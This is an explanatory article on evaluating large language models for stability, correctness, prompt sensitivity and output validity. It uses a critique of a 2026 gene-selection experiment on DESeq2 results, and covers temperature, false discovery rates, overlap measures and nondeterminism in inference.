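# Stability, correctness, sensitivity and validity: four separate questions in evaluating large language models

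## Background: model runs, reference answers and measures of overlap

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue any text it is given. Researchers evaluate these models by setting them tasks and scoring the answers. When a task is scientific, a laboratory can use the scores to help decide whether to give it to the model.

Suppose a biologist has a table of 127 genes, with a few statistics for each, and enough money to follow up 20 of them. The biologist gives the table to a model, asks for the 20 genes most likely to be real findings, and forbids the use of outside knowledge. The model returns 20 names. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave a request much like this to three commercial models and scored the answers in four ways. The scores match four things the biologist would want to know: whether the same request would produce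 the same list again, whether these are the right 20 genes, whether slightly different wording would change the list, and whether all 20 names are in the table.

These questions concern stability, correctness, prompt sensitivity and output validity. A good answer to one does not settle the others. For example, a model could return the same wrong list in all ten runs.

### How a model produces a run

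The prompt is the text the model receives, in this case the instructions and the table. A run is one complete answer from a model to one prompt with one input.

To produce a run, the model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then scores every token in its vocabulary by how well that token would continue the text, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. A gene identifier such as FBgn0261565 usually takes several of these steps to generate. The process doesn't require looking up the identifier in the table, as a database query would, so the tokens can form an identifier that looks valid but isn't in the table.

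In the usual method, called sampling, the software draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token, and they may continue to differ because each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it converts the scores into probabilities:

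pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 73% and 27%. The gap widens to 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5 and narrows to 62% and 38% at 2. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so by convention software picks the highest-scoring token every time at that setting.

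The order of the candidates is the same at every temperature. If the model gives its highest score to the wrong gene, it will return that gene in run after run at a temperature of 0. Lowering the temperature makes runs more alike, but it makes them better only if the highest-scoring candidate is correct.

Many recent models restrict the temperature setting or no longer have it. These models can write a hidden draft, usually called reasoning, before the visible answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that the model accepts a temperature only when reasoning is off (the default), and that requests that set one with reasoning on return an error. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse results on hard mathematics. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models,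 Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. Anyone who wants repeatable answers from such a model cannot rely on setting the temperature to zero, and has to run the prompt several times to see whether the answers vary.

### The scientific task: which genes differ between two groups

The statistics in the biologist's table come from differential expression analysis. Cells use a gene by copying it into RNA, and a sequencing machine can count how many RNA fragments in each sample match each gene. The analyst then compares samples from two groups, such as treated and untreated cells, and tests whether each gene's counts differ between the groups by more than the ordinary variation among samples would explain.

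That variation is hard to measure because experiments often have only two or three samples per group. In *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, Love, Huber and Anders (2014) introduced DESeq2, a program that compensates for small samples by pooling information across genes. It assumes that genes with similar average activity vary to a similar degree, and it pulls each gene's noisy estimate of variation towards the common trend. It then tests each gene separately and produces a table with one row per gene.

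The program's manual, which the software project Bioconductor publishes, works through an experiment on fruit fly cells with seven samples and 8,148 genes. In one row of the results, gene FBgn0261565 has a log2 fold change of −0.294, which means its activity in the treated cells is about 82% of that in the untreated cells (2^−0.294 ≈ 0.82). The standard error is 0.140. Dividing the log2 fold change by its standard error gives −2.09, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.036. If the treatment had no effect on this gene, a result at least this far from zero would occur 3.6% of the time.

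That would pass the conventional cutoff of 0.05 if only one gene had been tested. But the program ran 8,148 tests, and about 407 of them would have fallen below 0.05 by chance even if the treatment had affected no genes.

Analysts therefore control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the genes they select. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* describes how the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by m/k, where m is the number of tests and k is the p-value's position in the sorted list. DESeq2 lists the resulting adjusted p-values in its "padj" column.

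In the fly data, the gene in position 1,069 has a p-value of 0.0130366. Multiplying this by 8,148/1,069 gives 0.09937, the adjusted value in the manual's table. A gene's adjusted value also may not exceed that of the gene ranked after it. The gene in position 1,068 would come out slightly higher, at 0.09938, so it is given 0.09937 too. FBgn0261565 has an unadjusted p-value of 0.036, but its adjusted value is 0.206, which is above any usual cutoff.

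Papers often use "FDR ≤ 0.05" to mean that a gene's adjusted p-value is at most 0.05. The example in bihealth's *High Throughput Data Analysis* is a list of 500 genes at that cutoff. About 25 of them should be expected to be false positives, but the method does not identify which ones.

A Harvard bioinformatics group's teaching site, hbctraining, suggests a cutoff of 0.05 as a starting point, while DESeq2 defaults to 0.1. In the fly experiment, 853 genes pass the stricter cutoff and 1,069 pass the looser one. If both rates are taken at face value, about 43 genes in the shorter list and 107 in the longer one are false positives. The 216 genes added by the looser cutoff would then include about 64 false positives, or 30%. Genes between 0.05 and 0.10 are therefore, as a group, much more likely to be false positives than the 10% rate for the whole list would suggest. The biologist wants a model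 to choose from borderline genes like these.

DESeq2 follows fixed rules, so an analyst who runs it on the same counts with the same settings gets the same table. Researchers can apply a cutoff or ranking rule to that table to get a single list of genes. They can then use the list as a reference, the answer against which they score a model's outputs. A reference can also come from expert agreement or from later observations, such as the results of a follow-up experiment.

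A computed reference is correct only in a limited sense. Riasat presents the DESeq2 list as a consistent baseline and does not claim it is the biological truth. Love and colleagues point out that the number of significant genes depends as much on sample size and experimental design as on the biology. A model that matches the list perfectly has reproduced an analysis, but the match does not show whether those genes do anything in the tissue.

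### Comparing two lists

Checking whether every name is in the table requires only a lookup. The biologist's other three questions require comparing one list of genes with another, which may come from an earlier run, the reference, or a run with a reworded prompt. If the order of the genes does not matter, each list can be treated as a set, and two simple measures of overlap are commonly used.

The Jaccard index is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

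J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap coefficient has the same numerator, but its denominator is the size of the smaller set:

O(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

If two lists of 20 genes share 5, they contain 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 different genes in total. Their Jaccard index is 5/35 ≈ 0.14, and their overlap coefficient is 5/20 = 0.25.

A Jaccard index is easy to misread as a percentage of agreement. Two lists of 20 genes that have half their genes in common score only 10/30 = 0.33. Love and colleagues split a set of mouse samples into two halves, ranked the genes in each half by fold change, and compared the top 100 from each. Only 21 genes appeared in both lists. After they shrank the poorly supported fold changes towards zero, 81 did. The overlap coefficient rose from 0.21 to 0.81, and the Jaccard index from 0.12 to 0.68.

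Neither measure corrects for chance. Twenty genes drawn at random from the biologist's 127 would include, on average, about 3 of any given 20 (20 × 20/127), so 5 shared genes is not much more than chance would produce. Sharing 5 would be far less likely by chance if the genes were drawn from a table of 8,148, but each measure would give the same score in both cases.

When one of the two lists is a reference, we can also measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected genes that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference genes that the model selected. The table below shows scores for four possible outputs against a reference of 20 genes.

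| Output | Jaccard index | Overlap coefficient | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 genes, 5 of them in the reference | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 genes, including all 20 in the reference | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 genes, all in the reference | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| No genes | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |

The biologist would follow 80 false leads with the output of 100 genes, and would miss 16 of the 20 genes worth following with the output of 4. These opposite mistakes give the same Jaccard index and the same overlap coefficient, and only precision and recall distinguish them. The overlap coefficient always equals the larger of precision and recall, so it reaches 1 whenever one list contains the whole of the other. The Jaccard index depends on both precision and recall. If the lists share at least one gene, 1/J = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. For the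 output in the first row, 1/J = 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, so J is 1/7, or 0.14, as before.

The Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient are both undefined when both sets are empty, because each formula divides zero by zero. The overlap coefficient is also undefined when only one set is empty. Empty sets can occur in ordinary work. For example, if no gene in a table passes the cutoff, the correct answer is an empty list. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, sets the Jaccard index of two empty sets to 1 by convention, which fits the idea that identical answers agree completely. A scoring script that used 0 instead would give a correct empty list the lowest possible score.

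"Sensitivity" and "validity" each have two meanings in this field. "Sensitivity" can mean that an answer changes with the wording of the prompt, but statisticians also use it for recall, and Riasat uses it in both senses. "Validity" can mean that everything in an answer comes from the permitted set, or that a test's scores support the claim researchers base on them, which is called construct validity.

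## The gene-selection experiment that scored all four properties

Riasat ran DESeq2 on counts from GSE239514, a lung cancer dataset in the public Gene Expression Omnibus archive, and used the resulting table of genes throughout the experiment. No gene had an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less. There were 127 genes with values between 0.05 and 0.15, including 35 between 0.05 and 0.10. Riasat gave the models an identifier, a log2 fold change, test statistics and an adjusted p-value for each gene.

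The experiment tested GPT-5.2 (labelled ChatGPT in the results), Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0. All three now have successors. By July 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 on its page for GPT-5.2.

None of the models could use tools in the experiment, although OpenAI offers GPT-5.2 a shell for running commands and Google lets Gemini 3 execute code. A model that can run code could filter the table exactly with one line that keeps the rows whose adjusted p-value is in range. The experiment tests whether a model can filter and sort a table by generating text alone, which is harder. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would perform with a code tool.

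Six prompts carry the experiment:

| Prompt | What the model has to return | What the answer is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | All genes with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05 | The genes that meet this threshold (none) |
| P5 | All genes above 0.05 and up to 0.10 | The 35 genes in this range |
| P6 | The 20 "most likely true positives" among the 127, using both effect size and adjusted p-value | The 20 genes with the lowest adjusted p-values |
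| P7a | The same as P6, with stricter rules about the format | The answer to P7b |
| P7b | The top 20 of the 127, mainly by effect size, with the adjusted p-value only for breaking ties | The answer to P7a |
| P9 | A list of genes in explicit rank order | The order of the adjusted p-values |

"Effect size" here means the log2 fold change with its sign ignored, so a gene whose activity halves counts as much as one whose activity doubles.

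Three of the four scores use the Jaccard index. For stability, Riasat averaged it over all pairs of runs of the same prompt (45 pairs for ten runs). Correctness is the index between a model's list and the reference. Prompt sensitivity is the index between the P7a and P7b lists, so a low number means high sensitivity. For output validity, the paper counts the returned identifiers that were absent from the table. An appendix repeats the set comparisons with the overlap coefficient. Both measures ignore order, so a ranked list with the right genes in the wrong order would still score 1.00.

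### The results

The table below gives the Jaccard index before the slash and the overlap coefficient after it. A dash marks a value that Riasat treats as undefined.

| Comparison | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, correctness | 1.00 / – | 1.00 / – | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| P5, correctness | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| P6, correctness | 0.14 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
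| P6, stability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| P7a against P7b | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Identifiers not in the table, per run (ranked lists) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

All three models were perfectly stable on P6, but their correctness on that prompt ranged from 0 to 1. Riasat concludes that stability does not guarantee agreement with a statistical reference. Riasat also reports that models selected too many genes under the relaxed threshold, were highly sensitive to minor changes in wording, and produced plausible identifiers that were not in the input.

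The appendix gives the exact prompts and the size of each reference set. These details show that several of the scores measure something other than what their labels suggest.

### P1: a threshold that no gene met

The right answer to P1 is a count of zero and an empty list, which ChatGPT and Gemini evidently gave. Their scores are 1.00 because, by convention, two empty sets agree completely.

Those answers were correct, but they are poor evidence that either model can apply a threshold. A program that printed an empty list for every input would also have scored 1.00. A test of filtering needs a table with some genes that pass the threshold and some that fail.

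Claude's score is harder to interpret. In the results table, Riasat attributes the 0.00 to a failure to recover differentially expressed genes, but there were none to recover. When the reference is empty, the Jaccard index is 0 if the output contains any genes, so Claude most likely returned genes when none qualified. This is the opposite of the mistake given in the table, and it would lead a laboratory to spend money on false leads rather than overlook real findings. The score also doesn't show how bad the mistake was, since one wrong gene and a hundred wrong genes both give 0.

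Riasat also gives 0.00 for the overlap coefficient in this cell, where that measure is undefined. Presumably the scoring script writes 0 when only one of the two sets is empty. A script might also write 0 for an answer it failed to parse, so a formatting error is also possible.

### P5: how many genes the models returned

P5 has a usable reference, though the appendix describes it somewhat inconsistently. Riasat writes that genes in the relaxed range served as candidates and did not count as true positives, yet the P5 scores require a set of correct answers. The results table also labels the prompt "FDR ≤ 0.10", while the prompt itself excludes genes at or below 0.05. This second discrepancy is harmless because no gene was at or below 0.05, so both ranges contain the same 35 genes.

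The paper's tables give no list lengths for P5, but readers can calculate them from the two scores if each model returned the same list in every run.

Gemini most likely returned all 127 borderline genes. Its overlap coefficient of 1.00 means that either its list or the 35-gene reference contained the whole of the other. If Gemini's list had been inside the reference, its Jaccard index would be the length of the list divided by 35. That can't produce the index of 0.28, because nine genes would give 0.26 and ten would give 0.29. The reference must therefore have been inside Gemini's list, which makes the index 35 divided by the length of that list. Any length from 123 to 127 gives 0.28 after rounding, and there were exactly 127 borderline genes.

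ChatGPT returned 46 genes, 26 of them correct, which can be worked out from its overlap coefficient of 0.74 and Jaccard index of 0.47. If its list was at least as long as the 35-gene reference, the overlap coefficient is the number of correct genes divided by 35, and only 26 correct genes give 0.74. The Jaccard index is then 26 divided by the number of different genes in the two lists combined, which must be 55 to give 0.47. Subtracting the 35 reference genes leaves 20 wrong ones, so ChatGPT's list had 46 genes. No list shorter than the reference matches both scores. The closest, with 20 correct genes out of 27, has an overlap coefficient of 0.74 but a Jaccard index of 0.48.

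| Model | Genes returned (inferred) | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46 | 26 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemini | 127 | 35 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

These figures are inferred from rounded scores. The inference fails if a model's answers varied between runs, because its scores would then be averages. Riasat lists a public GitHub repository with the prompts, raw outputs, scoring scripts and reference tables, so each row could be checked by counting the genes in a single raw answer.

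If the inferences are right, the two models failed in different ways. A random draw of 46 genes from the 127 would include about 13 of the 35 correct ones. ChatGPT's 46 included 26, so it was using the adjusted p-values, but inaccurately. It wrongly included 20 genes and missed 9 correct ones. Gemini did no filtering, so its precision of 0.28 is the share of the 127 genes that were in range.

The two measures also rank the models in opposite orders, with ChatGPT ahead on the Jaccard index and Gemini getting a perfect score on the overlap coefficient. Riasat included the overlap coefficient as a check and reports that it follows the same qualitative trends as the Jaccard index, but it does not do so on P5.

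The models probably received only the 127-gene subset with P1 and P5, and Gemini copied all of it. The appendix describes the subset as the input for the ranking prompts, which suggests that P1 and P5 came with a larger table. But Gemini could hardly have picked exactly these 127 genes from a larger table, because P5 doesn't mention the upper limit of 0.15. A table of 20,000 human genes would also have been too long for GPT-5.2. At 30 tokens per row, it would come to 600,000 tokens, and OpenAI gives the model a limit of 400,000.

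### P6: a reference that leaves out half the request

Under P6, the model must choose 20 genes using both effect size and statistical evidence. The reference consists of the 20 genes with the lowest adjusted p-values, regardless of effect size. A model could therefore score badly despite following the prompt faithfully, and could score perfectly while ignoring effect size.

How far apart the two should be depends on how a model combines the criteria, which the prompt doesn't specify. One natural method multiplies the effect size by −log₁₀ of the adjusted p-value, so that larger effects and smaller p-values both raise the score. The adjusted p-values of the 127 genes range only from 0.05 to 0.15, which gives −log₁₀ values from 1.30 down to 0.82. Differences in p-value can therefore change the score by a factor of at most 1.6, and any gene whose log2 fold change is more than 1.6 times another's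 will rank above it whatever their p-values. Effect sizes vary by more than that in most such tables, and if they do in this group, they will largely decide the ranking.

Gemini's score of 1.00 means that it returned exactly the 20 genes with the lowest adjusted p-values. Riasat's table counts this as recovering the truth, but Gemini could equally have disregarded effect size. If the rows were already sorted by adjusted p-value, copying the first 20 would have produced the same score.

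ChatGPT's selection shared 5 genes with the reference, compared with about 3 expected by chance. That makes it nearly worthless as a ranking by adjusted p-value, but it might be a perfectly good ranking by both criteria, and the score can't show whether it is.

Riasat argues that computing the reference by fixed rules ensures that any disagreement comes from the model's behaviour and not from ambiguity in the reference. The rules do settle which 20 genes are in the reference, but they don't make those genes the answer to the question in the prompt. This mismatch is easy to fix by stating the ranking formula in the prompt and computing the reference with the same formula.

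### P7a and P7b: rewording or a new instruction

Riasat presents P7a and P7b as different wordings of the same task. But P7a keeps P6's instruction to use both criteria, while P7b's instruction is to rank primarily by effect size and consult the adjusted p-value only for ties or near-ties. A human analyst given these two instructions should produce two different lists. Riasat concedes in the appendix that the prompts "implicitly prioritize different objectives", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the task is the same.

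So the comparison measures responsiveness, the desirable change in output when the request changes, at least as much as prompt sensitivity, and this changes what every score in the row means.

Gemini's Jaccard index of 0.08 means that its two lists of 20 genes had 3 in common (3/37 ≈ 0.08). The paper treats this as high sensitivity to wording, but Gemini may simply have followed the instruction in P7b to rank by effect size, after ranking by adjusted p-value under P7a, as it apparently did under P6. If the two rankings are largely unrelated among these 127 genes, the lists should share about 3 genes by chance.

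ChatGPT kept 17 of its 20 genes, which would be expected if effect size already dominated its choices under P7a. Its P6 score is consistent with this. A list of 17 of the genes with the largest effects and 3 chosen for their low adjusted p-values would share 5 or 6 genes with the P6 reference if 2 or 3 of the 17 also had low p-values, and ChatGPT's list shared 5. This explanation is a conjecture, and it assumes that P6 and P7a produced much the same list, but it means that ChatGPT and Gemini could both have followed P7b correctly while getting very different scores for "sensitivity".

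Claude returned the same 20 genes for both prompts. That is a perfect result for robustness to rewording, but it looks more like a failure to respond to the changed criterion.

The experiment contains a better test of rewording. P6 and P7a make the same request in the same words and differ only in added rules, such as a demand for exactly 20 unique genes and no text outside the required format. A large difference between those two lists would be evidence of prompt sensitivity, but the results table has no row for this pair. Scoring Gemini's answer to P7b against the 20 genes with the largest effects would test whether it followed that prompt. Both prompts also required a one-sentence "rule" describing how the model had chosen. These rules might also help, but Riasat left them out of the quantitative evaluation. A stated rule doesn't prove how a model chose, but a rule that changed from one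 prompt to the other would be some evidence that the model had followed its instructions.

### Claude's row

Claude was perfectly stable, unaffected by the change from P7a to P7b, and wrong on every prompt that has a correctness score. For the ranked lists, Riasat counts 20 identifiers per run that were absent from the table. A caption in the appendix makes a slightly weaker claim, that Claude "frequently" returned lists consisting "largely" of such identifiers.

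A model that never used the table would produce the same row. It would generate plausible gene identifiers from its training data, and at a temperature of 0 it would tend to generate the same ones each time. It would name genes under P1, where none qualified, and almost none of its identifiers would match the reference under P5 or P6. Changing the ranking criterion would change its answers little, because the model would have no numbers to rank.

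This could have happened because a fault in the script that assembled the request kept the table from reaching Claude, or because the table arrived cut short. Or Claude might have received the whole table and generated identifiers without copying them from the rows. Only the last case is a failure of the model. The paper doesn't rule out the first two, and there is some reason to suspect them, because ChatGPT and Gemini returned identifiers from the table every time and copying strings out of a prompt is relatively easy for a language model.

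A mismatch in notation is another possible explanation for Claude's zeros. The same gene can be written as a symbol, such as TP53, or as a database code, such as ENSG00000141510, and some codes carry a version number after a full stop. An exact lookup would reject a correct gene written in the wrong notation. This explains the zeros less well than a missing table does, since under P1 any gene at all would have been wrong, but a glance at the raw outputs would be enough to exclude it.

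Either of two simple controls would have distinguished between these explanations. The experimenter could have asked each model to repeat the first and last rows of the table before starting the task, or rerun the prompts with a different table. If Claude had given the same 20 genes when the table changed, its answer could not have come from the table.

### Unequal conditions for the three models

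Riasat used each company's default settings for everything except temperature. The models were therefore not tested under the same conditions, because the defaults differ in whether the model writes a hidden draft before it answers.

GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting only with reasoning off, so it must have answered without reasoning first. Claude very probably did too. According to Anthropic, a developer has to request this kind of reasoning, which the company calls "extended thinking". *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business AWS, says the feature doesn't work with a modified temperature. Gemini 3, however, reasons by default, and Google sets the default level to high.

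So Gemini was probably the only one of the three that could work through the table before naming its first gene. A draft should help with sorting 127 numbers, which could explain some of Gemini's lead on P6, though it evidently didn't prevent the failure on P5. Gemini also ran at a temperature its maker warns against, so its results may understate its ability. The results are therefore weak evidence of which company's model is best at the task.

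Researchers also cannot repeat the design unchanged on the models that came next. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and the software developer Schmalbach notes from Google's documentation that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite do too.

### Where the table came from

Riasat describes the dataset as containing samples of lung tumours and of tumour-draining lymph nodes, the nodes that receive fluid from the area around a tumour. But Khalifa, Thébault and colleagues, who deposited the dataset, sequenced 25 lymph nodes from 16 patients and report no tumour samples in *Immune changes in hilar tumor draining lymph nodes* (2023). Twelve of the nodes came from six patients who had received chemotherapy and radiotherapy before surgery, and 13 came from ten patients who had gone straight to surgery. The archive summary, *Molecular and immune changes in tumor draining lymph nodes*,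 gives the same numbers and also mentions only nodes.

The results differ even more than the descriptions. Khalifa and colleagues also used DESeq2 to compare the two groups of patients and found 1,001 genes with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05 and at least a twofold change in activity. No gene in Riasat's table meets that p-value threshold, regardless of the size of its change in activity.

The two analyses must have differed in what they compared or how they compared it. Riasat doesn't state which groups the table compares, and a different grouping, a subset of the samples or an error in the labels could each have removed the signal. If the table compares tumours with lymph nodes, the zero is even more surprising, because different tissues normally differ in the activity of many genes.

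This doesn't matter for P1 and P5, because where the numbers came from doesn't affect whether a model can find the rows between 0.05 and 0.10. It does matter for P6, where the model must pick the genes "most likely" to be real findings. If the groups were mislabelled, the borderline genes may be mostly noise, and no ranking of them would be worth following up.

### Which of the paper's claims hold up

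The central claim, that a model can be perfectly stable and still wrong, holds despite all of this, because one good example is enough to support it. Claude's result is such an example, because it returned genes that aren't in the table, which are wrong under any ranking rule, with a stability of 1.00. ChatGPT's P6 result is not, because its list may have been a reasonable answer to the prompt. Even if Claude failed because the table never arrived, a researcher who checked only whether the runs agreed would have seen ten matching lists and had no reason to look for the fault.

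The outputs contained invented identifiers, but the cause is unknown, so this shouldn't be read as a fact about Claude Opus 4.5. If the reconstructed list sizes are right, there is good evidence that both ChatGPT and Gemini selected too many genes under the relaxed threshold.

The claim that minor changes in wording caused large changes in the answer is much weaker. It rests on two prompts that set different tasks, and the model with the lowest score may have followed its instructions most closely. Prompt sensitivity may well be a serious problem for these models, but this comparison can't establish that.

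The experiment used one table, and at a temperature of 0, ten identical answers carry little more information than one. A laboratory therefore can't use the scores to estimate how often a stable answer will be wrong on a new dataset, or how often a model will invent an identifier. Estimating either rate would take many tables with different numbers of qualifying genes, including some where the correct answer is an empty list.

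## Stability: whether repeated runs agree

All three models in Riasat's experiment scored 1.00 for stability on P6, so each must have returned the same set of genes in all ten runs. If one run had replaced just one of the 20 genes with another, the nine pairs that include that run would each have scored 19/21, and the mean over all 45 pairs would have been 0.98. Other researchers have usually found less agreement than this, even at a temperature of 0.

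### What to hold fixed and what to compare

Stability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same input. The model version and settings must also stay the same, because a change in either may make the runs differ. The version is the hardest to control. A company can redirect an undated model name to a newer model. A dated name fixes only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the company can still change the software that runs it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which warns that such changes can cause small differences in behaviour.

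A researcher also has to decide what counts as agreement. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" are different texts with the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked GPT-4o 250 multiple-choice questions about humorous edits of band and film names, ten times each. The model chose the same option in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions, but its text varied between runs on every question. A person would hardly notice these differences, but they might cause a program that expects a fixed format to fail. Researchers can also compare conclusions, since two runs may estimate slightly different effects and both support the finding that a treatment did nothing.

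The choice of measure can decide whether a model looks stable. Zhu and Zhang asked a model to rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, and sent the same 100 requests again at least a day later. The whole ranking matched in 78 cases and the top candidate in 95, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap of neighbours. Before the experiment, Zhu and Zhang had required the whole ranking to match in 99% of cases, so the model failed. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have called the model nearly stable. The measure should depend on how the ranking will be used. For example, a laboratory that will test only the top candidate needs only that candidate to stay the same.

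### Measures of agreement

The mean pairwise Jaccard index suits answers that are sets. For answers that are right or wrong as a whole, Atil and colleagues use the total agreement rate, the share of questions on which all N runs agree. They call it TARr@N when they compare the raw text and TARa@N when they compare the parsed answers.

The rate at which all runs agree falls as the number of runs rises, even if the model stays the same. If each run independently has a 95% chance of giving the model's usual answer, five runs will all give it 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and ten runs 60% (0.95¹⁰). Rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

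A measure without this problem is the probability that two runs agree. If a model gives answer k with probability pₖ, that probability is the sum of the squares:

P(two runs agree) = Σₖ pₖ²

If a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, two independent runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With only a few runs, putting the observed shares into this formula overestimates the probability on average, because it counts each run as agreeing with itself. Using the share of distinct pairs of runs that agree avoids this. If eight of ten runs answer A and two answer B, 28 pairs agree on A and one agrees on B, so the estimate is 29/45 = 0.64. This share is again the mean pairwise Jaccard index, because two single answers treated as sets score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

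Ratings need a measure that treats 7 and 8 as closer than 2 and 8. The usual choice is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items:

ρ = σ²(between items) / [σ²(between items) + σ²(between runs)]

Suppose a model rates articles from 1 to 10, its repeated ratings of one article have a variance of 1, and the articles' average ratings have a variance of 4. The correlation between two runs is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the articles were more similar, so that their average ratings had a variance of only 1, the correlation would drop to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, even though the model's repeated ratings varied no more. A published correlation therefore depends on the set of items as well as on the model.

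The same formula works for answers scored 0 or 1. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each, mostly at a temperature of 0.3, and scored each program as passing or failing. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On about 80% of problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five. Two programs that fail for different reasons count as agreeing, so this figure overstates how alike the programs were.

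### Why a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical runs

On most services, the same prompt can produce different text even at a temperature of 0, where no token is drawn at random. This happens because the tokens' scores vary slightly between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding and to the way servers group requests.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and the same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds the total of 1,238 to 1,240.

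Processors compute a model's scores from very long sums, which they split into parts. Servers handle several users' requests together in a batch, and batch size affects how the software splits the sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a program for running models. An identical batch would give identical scores, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests.

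The differences are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. Their order can then reverse, and the two texts diverge. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that this affects reasoning models most, because an early divergence can grow over a long draft. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts. After it changed the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

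A laboratory that runs an open model on its own hardware can use software designed to keep batch size from affecting the output, but it still has to check that repeated runs agree. Zhu and Zhang used such software, and their rankings matched 98.7% of the time on a quiet server but only 89% with eight other streams of requests running. Atil and colleagues got identical runs from a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations.

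### How stable models have been in practice

Atil and colleagues made the first systematic measurements, on models that are now old. They ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed random seed. A model's accuracy differed by up to 15% between its best and worst runs. Given 100 college mathematics questions, with a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of them. It answered 88 correctly at least once, but only 44 correctly every time. Longer answers tended to be less stable, which fits the explanation above, since each extra token is another chance for a near-tie to reverse.

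Repeated runs still disagreed in measurements from 2026. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems five times each, again at a temperature of 0. On average, a model changed its answer about twice for every three problems. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge whether converted database code still did the same thing, and it changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. Zhu and Zhang repeated their ranking test with four providers, and the typical share of matching rankings ranged from 74% to 88%. In a separate test of one provider, the share was about the same within a day (80.5%) as across days (80.0%).

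Riasat's perfect scores are still possible because a list of genes is much shorter than a worked solution, the Jaccard index ignores changes in order, and copying the top rows of a sorted table would involve few near-ties.

### How many runs are needed

Ten identical runs are weaker evidence of stability than they look. Suppose that a model departs from its usual answer in a fraction q of runs. The chance of seeing no departure in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with n identical runs at 95% confidence:

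q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs this is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26, so Riasat's ten matching lists don't rule out a model that returns a different list one time in five.

| Identical runs | Highest departure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Runs sent within the same minute may be processed under the same server load and agree more often than runs sent at different times, so it's safer to spread them out. Zhu and Zhang found that agreement within a day varied from 78% to 82.5% over five days, and nothing in the responses showed which day had the lowest agreement. The limit also applies only to one prompt with one input, and the candidates in the next table of genes may be more closely matched.

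### Repeated runs of a whole data analysis

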